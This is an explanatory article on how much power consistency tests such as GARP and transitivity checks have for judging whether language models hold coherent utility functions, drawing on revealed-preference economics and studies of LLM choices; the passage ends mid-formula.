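# How much power do rationality tests have against AI systems with incoherent values?

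## What does it mean to test whether an AI system has a utility function?

In economics, a rationality test checks whether a set of choices is consistent. A researcher records what someone picked from several menus and looks for contradictions, such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and then juice over tea. If there are none, some ranking of the options explains every choice. The researcher can express that ranking as a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the chooser always picks the available option with the highest number. Economists have run such tests on shoppers, students, children and pigeons. Since 2023, researchers have also run them on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly to find out whether the models have values of their own.

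Passing a rationality test is informative only if an incoherent chooser would probably have failed it. Economists call this probability of failure the test's power, and they have studied it since the 1980s because some sets of menus give a chooser almost no opportunity to be inconsistent.

The problem bears directly on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The paper concluded that the larger models have coherent preferences, that utility functions describe those preferences well, and that value systems have already emerged in AIs. More contradictions in the models' choices would presumably have counted against these conclusions. How many more depends on how a model without stable values chooses, and on how often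 the questions would have led it to contradict itself.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "agent A prefers X to Y", and adds indifference for options that the agent values equally. A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and the same applies to "at least as good as". A preference cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, violates transitivity.

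With finitely many options, these two conditions are enough to construct the numbers by counting. Each option's score is the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. Suppose X is at least as good as Y. By transitivity, X is also at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so X's score is at least as high as Y's. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, X's score is higher, because it includes X itself and Y's score does not. An agent that always takes the best available option therefore takes the one with the highest score.

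This argument does not involve pleasure, goals or strength of desire. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as scores of 1,000, 2 and 1. Having a utility function in this sense means ranking the options without gaps or cycles, which is less than the phrase "value system" suggests.

A person can have cyclic preferences without being careless. In a case the encyclopedia retells, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. The other two colours tie in each comparison. The person therefore has a good reason to prefer box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Such preferences can cost money. A stamp collector with cyclic preferences who will pay ten cents for each preferred swap can pay thirty cents and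 end up with the original stamp.

### Forced choices and budget sets

Researchers test language models' preferences in two main formats. One is the forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of two or more options. Mazeika and colleagues described two states of the world, labelled A and B, and told the model to answer with only the letter of the one it preferred. They asked in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option is counted as indifferent. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers reduced the number of queries with a procedure that picks the most informative pairs to ask about next. When a study does cover every pair and allows no ties, checking every set of three options is enough to rule out cyclic preferences, because a longer cycle can exist only if some three options also form one.

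In a forced-choice test, a model must reply "A" or "B" and cannot reply that it has no preference. The format therefore imposes completeness, and the model can fail only transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues use the decisiveness of a model's answers as a proxy for completeness, but concede that decisive answers could still be randomly arranged.

The other format comes from consumer theory. A budget set contains all the bundles a chooser can afford at given prices and income. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods, and changed the prices across the 25 tasks in each data set. The four versions used meat and tomatoes, two risky assets, money now and money in a month, and money for the decision maker and money for a stranger. The model repeated each version 100 times, completing 10,000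 tasks in total. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the risk and sharing versions with four later models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, again over 25 tasks.

A single allocation gives more information than a single forced choice, because whoever takes one bundle passes over everything else in the budget set. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone chose over an available alternative, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Mazeika and colleagues instead class the answers to their prompts as stated preferences, although one can also analyse an answer as verbal behaviour, like any other choice.

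### GARP and Afriat's theorem

For budget choices, the condition that corresponds to "no cycles" is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe it as the absence of revealed preference cycles that contain a strict relation. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give the symbols. Write pₜ for the prices in task t and xₜ for the bundle the chooser took, so that pₜ · xₜ is what the bundle cost. If

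pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · xₛ,

then the chooser could have afforded xₛ in task t and took xₜ, which directly reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ. Write xₜ R xₛ when a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. GARP then requires, for every pair of tasks, that

if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ · xₛ ≤ pₛ · xₜ.

In words, if the choices rank xₜ at least as high as xₛ, xₜ must have cost at least as much as xₛ in the task where the chooser took xₛ.

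Two tasks are enough for a violation. Suppose a model has 100 points in each.

| | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Bundle chosen | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other task's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 100 | 80 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 100 | 80 |

In task 1, the model could have bought the task 2 bundle and had 20 points left for more food. It didn't, so if it prefers more food to less, the task 1 bundle must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, its choice in task 2 implies that the task 2 bundle has the higher utility. No utility function that increases with food can fit both choices.

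Now suppose the model had bought 40 meat and 30 tomatoes in task 1, and 30 meat and 40 tomatoes in task 2. Each bundle would have cost 110 points at the other task's prices, which is over budget, so neither choice would reveal a preference between the two bundles. The choices would satisfy GARP, but there would have been little risk of a violation.

Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains the choices. For every bundle, the function must rank some nearby bundle slightly higher. Without that restriction, a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any data. The theorem also shows that if any such function exists, there is also a continuous and concave one that never falls as quantities rise.

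Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that a model whose answers satisfy GARP has met every restriction that utility maximisation places on those answers, so no other test of utility maximisation could reject it on the same data. This guarantee covers only the data collected, and a twenty-sixth budget might produce a violation that was not possible with the first twenty-five. Andrews also points out that many utility functions can fit the same finite data, so a pass does not identify a single one. GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists often report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far they must shrink the budgets before the violations disappear.

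### False alarms, missed violations and power

A test of this kind can be wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm when a chooser with a stable utility function produces a violation because it slips, misreads a prompt or answers with some randomness. It can also miss incoherence when an incoherent chooser happens to pass.

Missed violations matter more in rationality tests than in most statistical tests because researchers hope to keep the null hypothesis. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, and investigators report a discovery when they reject it. In a rationality test, the null hypothesis is that the chooser is coherent, and researchers who report that a model has a utility function have failed to reject it. Whether that failure is evidence of coherence depends on how likely the test was to reject the hypothesis if the model was incoherent.

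Power is the probability that a test detects a violation by an incoherent benchmark, meaning a specified chooser without a single stable utility function. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out, a researcher needs a model of irrational behaviour before computing power. In economics, this is usually a consumer who picks at random from the affordable bundles. The smallest possible test has three options and one forced choice between each pair. There are eight possible patterns of answers, and two of them are cycles, which fail the test. A model that flips a coin each time therefore fails with probability 1/4. A model with the cyclic preferences of the ornament buyer always fails. A model that adopts a fresh ranking in each conversation, and answers all three questions within one, never fails. The same test therefore has power 1/4, 1 or 0, depending on the benchmark.

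If a coherent chooser always passes, then a pass multiplies the odds that a system is coherent, as opposed to choosing like a given benchmark, by 1/(1 − power). A test on one triple of options has power of 0.25 against the coin flipper, so the factor is 4/3 and a pass is very weak evidence of coherence. With power of 0.99, the factor would be 100.

### Choices that vary from run to run

Language models complicate testing because they can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Chen and colleagues set it to 0 in their main condition, so that the model's answers were deterministic, and also tried 0.5 and 1. Other researchers repeat each question many times and analyse how often the model picks each option.

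The standard tool for such frequencies is the random utility model, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Mazeika and colleagues use a version with bell-curve noise. Each outcome x has a mean μₓ and a standard deviation σₓ, and the model picks x over y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the odds of picking one option over another depend only on the difference between their scores.

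Noise of this sort can produce many cycles from a single stable ranking. Suppose a Bradley–Terry chooser picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The formula then implies that it picks A over C about 69% of the time. If a researcher asks each question once, the answers form a cycle about 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Random utility models exist largely to avoid mistaking every such cycle for proof of incoherence.

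The remedy brings back the problem of missed violations, though. A random utility model fits a coin flipper perfectly if all the scores are equal, because noise then decides every choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which examines how models rank seven moral principles, shows how much the strictness of the standard matters. Its weak utility model requires a model's judgments to agree with one ranking at least half the time on every pair, and its high certainty model requires at least 90%. Coin flipping agrees with every possible ranking exactly half the time, so it meets the weak standard but falls far short of the strict one.

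A language model's answers to a single prompt can fit a utility function automatically. The model's final step turns a score for each candidate word into a probability, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that this is already equivalent to the standard random utility model. No answer to that prompt could therefore count against the hypothesis that the system has a utility function. Researchers can test the hypothesis only by comparing answers across prompts and checking whether the same scores still fit.

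One testable consequence is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven models and four tasks. Each task had fifty items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and four wordings. The study rejected a single noisy ranking in nearly all cases, and the violations persisted when wording and order were held fixed.

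Their test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every option. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fit is looser because it gives each outcome its own standard deviation. If A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10, then A beats B almost always and B beats C 54% of the time, but A beats C only 58% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though one fixed set of scores produced them all. The more the noise is allowed to differ between options, the fewer patterns of choice can count as evidence against the utility function.

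### Three claims

Writing about these tests often treats three different claims as one: that a model's choices are not random, that one utility function fits them, and that the model has that utility function.

Choices can be far from random and still fit no single utility function. Chawla and colleagues give an example from dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. A coin flipper would not strongly favor either person in any of these comparisons. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model mixes several rankings, each consistent in itself. A test can therefore rule out coin flipping without showing that the model has a single utility function.

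Fitting a utility function to a system's choices is different from showing that the system has one, and researchers treat this distinction differently. Chen and colleagues write that language models can act "as if" they are rational decision makers. Chawla and colleagues also write "as if", and say they are not explaining the mechanism. Mazeika and colleagues start from choices that resemble those of an agent with a utility function, but later write that models "possess" utilities. They support this stronger wording with further evidence that simple statistical probes can predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and that the largest models name their highest-utility option in more than 60% of free-form answers.

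How much evidence is needed beyond choices that fit a utility function depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main positions. Behaviourists hold that preferences only summarise patterns of choice, so if a model's choices fit a utility function, no further evidence is needed. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that lie behind choices. Some mentalists say machines have no such states, in which case no test of choices could show that a model has preferences. Functionalists identify preferences by their role in producing behaviour, and on some versions preferences are real to the extent that the best explanation of the behaviour requires them.

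The functionalist reading is the one experimenters can test, because it implies that a model's utility function should matter outside the questionnaire used to derive it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits a utility ranking to each of seven models in four domains, from religions to policies. The rankings correctly predict 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the models also pass the paper's transitivity checks. But behavioural experiments based on the same rankings show a gap between what the models choose in the questionnaire and what they act on.

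## When would even random choices pass?

A coin flipper's chance of passing a consistency test depends on how many questions the researcher asks and which ones. For small tests, the researcher can calculate this chance before collecting any answers by dividing the number of answer patterns that pass by the total number of possible patterns.

### Comparing every pair

Suppose a researcher asks once about every pair among n options and allows no ties. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs with two possible answers each, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns. A pattern without cycles puts the options in a strict order, and each order corresponds to exactly one pattern. There are n! possible orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The chance that a coin flipper produces no cycle is therefore

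n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Chance that coin flips pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

The last column is also the test's area, the share of all possible answer patterns that pass. Economists use the area when they score consistency and power together. A coin flipper usually passes with three options, which take 3 questions, but almost never passes with ten, which take 45. If a model answers all 45 questions without a cycle, the odds that it is coherent rather than flipping coins rise by a factor of about ten million.

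With hundreds of options, a single inconsistent choice can rule out a perfect score, so researchers may instead report the share of triples (sets of three options) that are cyclic. If every choice is a coin flip, each triple has a one in four chance of being cyclic. Ten options contain 120 triples, so random choices produce 30 cycles on average.

The share of cyclic triples is easy to misread, because it can't go much above a quarter when there are many options. For an even number of options n, at most (n³ − 4n)/24 triples can be cyclic. With 500 options that is 5,208,250 out of 20,708,500, or 25.15%, so almost 75% of triples are transitive even in the most cyclic case. A model with 90% transitive triples still has 40% as many cycles as a coin flipper, so it is less coherent than the 90% might suggest.

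### Comparisons that form a tree

Asking about every pair takes many questions when there are many outcomes. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used make 124,750 pairs. But if a researcher skips most of the pairs, the test may lose all its power.

We can draw each option as a point and each comparison as a line between two points. A preference cycle must follow the lines back to its starting point, so it needs a closed loop. Mathematicians call a network that connects all its points without any loops a tree. If the comparisons form a tree and the researcher asks about each pair only once, no answers can produce a cycle.

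Linking 500 outcomes in this way takes only 499 comparisons. The researcher could compare one outcome, such as receiving a pet parrot, with each of the others, or arrange the outcomes in a row and compare each with the next. Either way, the researcher can construct a utility function that fits any answers by giving one outcome a score of 0 and working outwards along the links, adding 1 when the next outcome won its comparison and subtracting 1 when it lost. The test therefore has zero power against the coin flipper and every other benchmark, including a chooser whose preferences are cyclic.

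One more comparison creates a loop, and random choices are less likely to form a cycle in a longer loop. If each choice is a coin flip, a loop of k comparisons forms a cycle with probability 2/2^k, since only two of the 2^k patterns run all the way round in one direction. This is 1/4 for a loop of three, 1/8 for a loop of four and 1/512 for a loop of ten. In a row of 500 outcomes, the probability is 1/4 if the 500th comparison joins two outcomes that are two places apart, but practically zero if it joins the two ends.

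A large set of comparisons can be useless if the researcher looks for the wrong kind of cycle. Suppose half of the 500 outcomes concern people and half concern AIs, and a model compares every outcome about people with every outcome about AIs. That takes 62,500 questions, just over half of all possible pairs, but any three outcomes include two of the same kind, which are never compared. A researcher who checked only triples would therefore find no cycles, whatever the model answered. Checking loops of four outcomes would expose random choices, because there are nearly a billion such loops and random choices would make about one in eight of them cyclic.

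### Two budgets

Budget tests have the same weakness. Suppose a chooser has 12 points to spend on two goods, x and y. In task 1, x costs 1 point per unit and y costs 2, so the chooser can afford any bundle on the line x + 2y = 12. In task 2 the prices are swapped, so the line is 2x + y = 12. The lines cross at 4 units of each good.

The usual benchmark for incoherence, which Bronars introduced in the 1980s, is a chooser that picks a point at random on each line. Its choices violate GARP if each bundle would have cost less than 12 points at the other task's prices. The task 1 bundle meets this condition when 2x + y < 12, which holds on the part of the line where x is below 4. Since x can be anything from 0 to 12, that is a third of the line. By symmetry, the task 2 bundle meets it when y is below 4, also a third of the line. The probability of a violation is therefore 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about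 11%. For larger tests, economists estimate this probability by simulation.

The meat and tomato budgets described earlier have the same shape, with 100 points instead of 12. A random chooser would pass that test eight times out of nine, which is a failure rate of about 11%. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) reports a similar failure rate, about 12%, for simulated random choices from two crossing budgets.

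If the lines do not cross, the probability of a violation is zero. Suppose task 2 comes with 30 points, so its line is 2x + y = 30. The chooser can then afford everything from task 1 with points to spare, so any choice in task 2 reveals a preference for that bundle over the task 1 bundle. No choice in task 1 can reveal the opposite, because every bundle on the task 2 line costs at least 15 points at task 1 prices. Budget lines also fail to cross in real data. Andreoni and colleagues cite a warning by Blundell, Browning and Crawford that GARP tests on annual household spending may be weak, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. Each year's budget then tends to contain the previous year's.

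Crossing budgets don't guarantee much power either. To violate GARP in the 12-point example, the chooser must spend more than two-thirds of its points on the more expensive good in both tasks. A model that spends a random share between 40% and 60% on each good never does this, so it always passes. Andreoni and colleagues likewise argue that a test of human subjects will probably miss incoherence if the budgets cross far from where people choose.

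Some experiments draw a separate set of random budgets for each participant, which can make comparisons between participants misleading. *Correcting for Random Budgets in Revealed Preference Experiments* (2022) gives the extreme case of two people with two budgets each. Only the first person's budgets cross, so only that person can violate GARP, and the second person's passing doesn't show that they are more rational. Such cases become unlikely as the number of budgets grows.

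Adding tasks raises power only if their answers can conflict. Suppose 24 tasks consist of 12 copies of the 12-point example, each with its own two goods. Choices about meat and tomatoes can't contradict choices about tea and coffee, so a random chooser passes all 12 tests with probability (8/9)¹², or about 24%. If all 24 tasks involved the same two goods, contradictions could arise in up to 276 pairs of tasks, depending on the prices.

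### Redescribing the options

All these calculations assume that an option counts as the same option when it appears in another question. Dropping this assumption can make any test trivial, since any set of choices could then pass.

Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function over A, B and C fits these choices. But we can describe each option more finely, as "A when the alternative is B", "A when the alternative is C" and so on. This gives six options, each appearing in only one question, so the choices can't form a loop. A utility function that gives 1 to each option the model picked and 0 to each option it rejected fits all three choices.

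Philosophers have long worried that utility functions are too easy to fit to choices. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites Yoaav Isaacs's *Duty and knowledge* (2014) as arguing that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. If the choices form a cycle, this is true only if the options can be redescribed or the fit can include errors.

In AI safety, the issue arose from coherence arguments, which start from the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes do worse by its own standards than it could have, as when the stamp collector pays thirty cents to get the same stamp back. A very capable AI would avoid such losses, so it should look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Many in the field consider such maximisers dangerous.

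Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that every possible agent already fits this description. Take any policy, meaning a rule that gives the agent's action after any history of events. Let h be the history so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy, however strange the behaviour it produces, maximises a utility function that gives 1 for each step that follows the policy and 0 for each step that departs from it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches around. The same construction works for a coin flipper after the fact, with a utility function that gives 1 to each answer the coin produced.

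Shah argued that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. If utility can depend on the whole history, every pattern of choices also passes every rationality test, so the tests have zero power.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives the example of someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks like a preference cycle that cost $150. But if the options are complete histories of the world, the traveller may just like going round in a circle.

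According to the blog post, requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at one moment does not solve the problem, because the traveller never returns to quite the same state. By the end they are slightly older, have new memories and may be sunburned. The mathematics of utility does not require us to ignore such differences, but in everyday life we do. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we conclude that they were inconsistent, even though they now remember the first offer.

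### Restricting the options

The main reply is that the claim "this system maximises utility" has content once we specify what the utility is about. The blog post *a simple toy coherence theorem* proves this for a simple case. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, each action has a known result, and only the final state has any value. Suppose the agent can reach any state from any other in one step, but always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, an agent that starts in state S could have gone anywhere and stayed, so S must be at least as good as every other state. The same holds for every starting state, so the behaviour is optimal only if all states are equally good.

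The theorem generalises this example. Some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good. If rewards can also depend on what happens along the way, this result no longer holds, and any policy is optimal for some rewards. The post concludes that coherence is about utility "over some specific stuff", and that people overlook this when they make the familiar complaint that utility functions can fit any behaviour.

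The reply is correct, but a test with some content can still have very little power. With three states and a single move that can end in any of them, there are 27 policies, since a policy assigns a destination to each of the three starting points. Only six of these policies use all three destinations and so force the three values to be equal. A random policy therefore fails the theorem's standard with probability 6/27, or 22%. With ten states, the probability drops to 0.04%, because a random policy almost always leaves out at least one destination. A value function can then rank that state last and all the others equally.

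Ties cause most of this weakness. If all three states must have different values, the agent must head for the same best state wherever it starts. Only three of the 27 policies do this, so a random policy fails with probability 24/27, or 89%. The power of this small test against random policies is therefore 0, 22% or 89%, depending on whether utility is defined over histories, final states with ties allowed, or final states without ties.

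Restricting the options creates a problem, because some reasonable goals depend on history. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* mentions a writer who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any single year does not show whether the writer succeeded. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song may not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. If a researcher describes the options too coarsely, such people can appear incoherent when they are not. The post concludes that formal coherence is a poor way to predict behaviour, and that any useful version depends on which features humans consider important. Its author later lost confidence in the details but stands by the overall argument.

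This conclusion is too pessimistic for experiments, where researchers can decide what counts as the same option before they see the answers. They can also test whether a finer description predicts anything new. If the traveller likes going round in circles, they should also pay for circular trips elsewhere. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever the traveller just did makes no such prediction. Ajayi and colleagues similarly hold that the real test of a language model's preferences is whether they carry over to new cases, such as stronger and weaker versions of an outcome the model has already judged.

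In a forced-choice test, it is natural to treat two options as the same if they describe the same outcome, wherever they appear in the prompt. If the letters counted as the options instead, a model that always answers "A" would have a perfectly consistent preference for "A" over "B". When the outcomes count as the options, the same model is inconsistent, because it prefers a parrot to a pay rise when the parrot comes first and a pay rise to a parrot when the order is reversed.

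## How do economists measure the power of a rationality test?

In 1982, the economist Hal Varian tested post-war US consumption data against GARP and found no violations. Taken at face value, this meant that one utility function could explain a whole country's spending. Swofford and Whitney (1987), in *Nonparametric Tests of Utility Maximization and Weak Separability*, also found that quarterly per capita figures for consumption, leisure and monetary assets were consistent with utility maximisation.

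Alston and Chalfant (1992), in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, name Varian himself among the economists who pointed out a more mundane explanation, that violations are unlikely when incomes grow a lot and relative prices change little. Two years can contradict each other directly only if each year's spending would have covered the other year's bundle. In annual US data on meat consumption, a later year's spending would have covered an earlier year's bundle in 581 comparisons, but an earlier year's spending would have covered a later year's bundle in only 73.

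In an example that Alston and Chalfant adapt from Gross, a small rise in income is enough to hide incoherence. A consumer with $10,000 a year spends 10% of it on one good and 90% on another, then swaps the two shares the next year. The first good costs $99 and the second $101 in the first year, and both cost $100 in the second. Each year's bundle would have cost about $9,920 at the other year's prices, so the consumer could have afforded either bundle in both years, and the choices violate GARP. But if the consumer's income had risen by just 1% in the second year, the second bundle would have cost $10,019 at first-year prices. The consumer could not have afforded it in the first year, so a complete reversal of tastes would have passed the test.

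### Bronars's procedure

Counting affordable bundles shows whether violations are possible, but not how likely they are. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, estimated the likelihood by simulation. His benchmark, the chooser that picks a random point on each budget line, came from Gary Becker's 1962 model of irrational consumers. The procedure is:

1. Take the prices and incomes from the real data set.
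2. Draw a random point on each budget line.
3. Check whether the resulting choices satisfy GARP.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Report the share of simulated data sets that violate GARP. This share is the power.

With two goods, step 2 means drawing one good's share of spending at random between 0 and 1. With more goods, the researcher draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each good, calculates −ln u, and divides each result by the total to get the shares. Dividing the raw random numbers by their total would bunch the choices towards equal shares.

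Bronars also proposed two benchmarks with less scattered random choices. In one, spending is equal across goods on average but varies less than under uniform choice. In the other, random choices are centred on what people actually bought. Andreoni and colleagues applied all three benchmarks to two experiments. In the sharing experiment, which Andreoni and Miller published in 2002, 142 subjects divided tokens between themselves and another person on eight budgets. In the risk experiment, subjects faced more budgets and traded a bigger prize against a better chance of winning it.

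| Who chooses | Violate GARP in sharing experiment | Violate GARP in risk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, uniform | 75% | 91% |
| Simulated, equal shares on average | 59% | 80% |
| Simulated, centred on actual choices | 44% | 86% |
| Real subjects | 9% | 44% |

Uniform choice, the standard benchmark, gives both experiments their highest power. Against this benchmark, passing the sharing test multiplies the odds that a subject is coherent by 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4. Thirty-four other subjects in Andreoni and Miller's study faced eleven budgets instead of eight. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, says the study reported power of 78.1% with eight budgets and 94.7% with eleven. At 94.7%, a pass multiplies the odds by about 19.

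Researchers can also find a lower bound on power without simulation, using the simple algebraic expressions in Aizcorbe's *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (1991). A random choice on budget B affects both the comparison of A with B and the comparison of B with C, so violations in the two comparisons are not independent. The bound therefore uses only comparisons that share no budget. Suppose 24 budgets for the same two goods form 12 separate pairs, and random choices violate GARP within each pair with probability 1/9, as in the 12-point example. The power is then at least 1 − (8/9)¹², or about 76%. Violations between budgets in different pairs can only raise it.

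### Resampling real choices

Real people do not choose uniformly at random, as Becker's consumer does. In the sharing experiment, 28% of subjects always kept everything, and in more than 85% of choices subjects both kept and gave a multiple of ten tokens. Andreoni and colleagues object that the uniform benchmark ignores such patterns, so it can overstate power when the budget lines cross far from where people choose. Varian also criticised uniform choice but, as Hjertstrand notes, conceded in 2006 that few alternatives seemed to work with the same data.

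Andreoni and Miller instead built synthetic subjects from their real subjects' choices. For each budget, they pooled all the real subjects' choices and gave each synthetic subject one drawn at random from that pool. The test's power is the share of synthetic subjects who violate GARP.

Resampling real subjects' choices can give a higher or lower power than uniform choice. Suppose there are two budget lines for two goods, and a subject violates GARP exactly when they choose from a particular stretch of each line. If a share p of real subjects choose from the stretch on the first line and a share q from the stretch on the second, a synthetic subject violates GARP with probability p × q. If no real subject violated GARP, nobody chose from both stretches, so p + q is at most 1 and p × q is at most 1/4. In an example from Andreoni and colleagues, resampling gives power of either 25% or 0%, depending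 on where the real subjects chose, while uniform choice gives about 12% in both cases.

In the actual experiments, resampling gave power of 77% for sharing and 75% for risk, whereas under uniform choice the risk experiment had clearly higher power. The risk experiment had more budgets, but people's choices in the sharing experiment clustered near the points where the budget lines crossed.

Resampling mixes choices from people with different tastes. A synthetic subject may keep everything on one budget, like a selfish person, and split the money equally on the next, like an egalitarian, so it could be far more erratic than any real subject. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted version, which draws mostly from people who chose similarly on the other budgets. A bandwidth h sets how similar they must be. In the sharing experiment, the power was 73% with h = 10, 36% with h =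 1 and 15% with h = 0.1. In the risk experiment, it was 66%, 49% and 44%.

Andreoni and colleagues say there is no clearly optimal bandwidth, h. As h approaches zero, the synthetic subjects become copies of the real ones, and the measured power becomes the share of real subjects who failed the test. If all the real subjects were coherent, the measured power would be zero however demanding the test was. A useful benchmark therefore has to be less coherent than the subjects, and their choices alone can't determine how much less.

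### How close a subject came to failing

Andreoni and colleagues also propose several indices that don't require a full model of how an incoherent chooser behaves. Most measure how much a subject's choices or budgets would have to change to produce a violation.

The Afriat Power Index is the smallest factor g by which the researcher must expand the budgets to create a violation. With expanded budgets, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ if

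g(pₜ · xₜ) ≥ pₜ · xₛ.

In the earlier meat and tomato example that satisfied GARP, the model had 100 points in each task, and each bundle would have cost 110 at the other task's prices. The budgets must grow by 10% before the choices conflict, so g is 1.1. A value close to 1 means the subject passed a demanding test.

Multiplying g by the CCEI gives the Afriat Confidence Index, which is below 1 if the violations are more than negligible and above 1 if the subject passed by a clear margin. In the example that violated GARP, each bundle cost only 80 points at the other task's prices. The model's CCEI is therefore 0.8 and its g is 1, which gives a confidence index of 0.8.

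Andreoni and colleagues treat index values from 0.95 to 1.05 as passing a stringent test, which allows small violations. By this standard, 82% of subjects in the sharing experiment passed, 2% failed and 16% faced a test too weak to be informative. In the risk experiment, the figures were 75%, 15% and 10%. The index can overstate how stringent a test is, though, because g depends only on the pair of budgets closest to a violation. One well-placed pair can give a good score even if all the other budgets cross far from the subject's choices.

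For the Jittering Index, the researcher adds bell-curve noise to a subject's choices and finds the smallest standard deviation, s, at which 5% of the noisy copies violate GARP. The index is

s / √c,

where c is the 5% critical value of an F distribution, a standard tool for comparing two variances. For eight budgets and two goods, c is about 3.4, so the index is a little over half of s. The test counts as powerful if the natural noise in the subject's choices is at least as large as the index.

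This requires an estimate of the natural noise, which Andreoni and colleagues base on rounding. In the sharing experiment, rounding to multiples of ten amounts to noise of about 5% of the length of a budget line. With that much noise, at least 38% of the tests would count as powerful. If other errors doubled the noise, about 95% would.

The Optimal Placement Index compares a budget with the best one the researcher could have used at the same prices. Take a subject's choice on one budget. Let d/D be the share of a second budget line on which a choice would contradict it, and let e/E be that share after the researcher moves the second line so that it passes through the subject's choice. The index is

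(d/D) / (e/E).

In the 12-point example, suppose the subject buys 2 units of x and 5 of y in task 1. A third of the task 2 budget line would contradict this choice. The bundle costs only 9 points at task 2 prices, so a 9-point budget line would pass through it, and five-ninths of that line would contradict the choice. The index is (1/3)/(5/9), or 60%.

When Andreoni and colleagues averaged this index over all pairs of budgets, the median subject scored below 15% in both experiments. Using only the best match for each budget raised the median to between 55% and 60%. Subjects who kept everything could score 100%, because their choices lay where budget lines met at the edge of the graph. The index can therefore rate a fairly easy test as perfectly efficient.

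These indices are useful for comparing designs, but they are not probabilities and have no natural threshold for "high power". A researcher can't use them to calculate how much passing a test should raise the odds of coherence.

### Varying the amount of randomness

Hjertstrand returns to probabilities but makes the consumer only partly random. If w is the share of spending that a subject actually devoted to a good and u is a uniformly random share, the simulated share is

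(1 − λ)w + λu.

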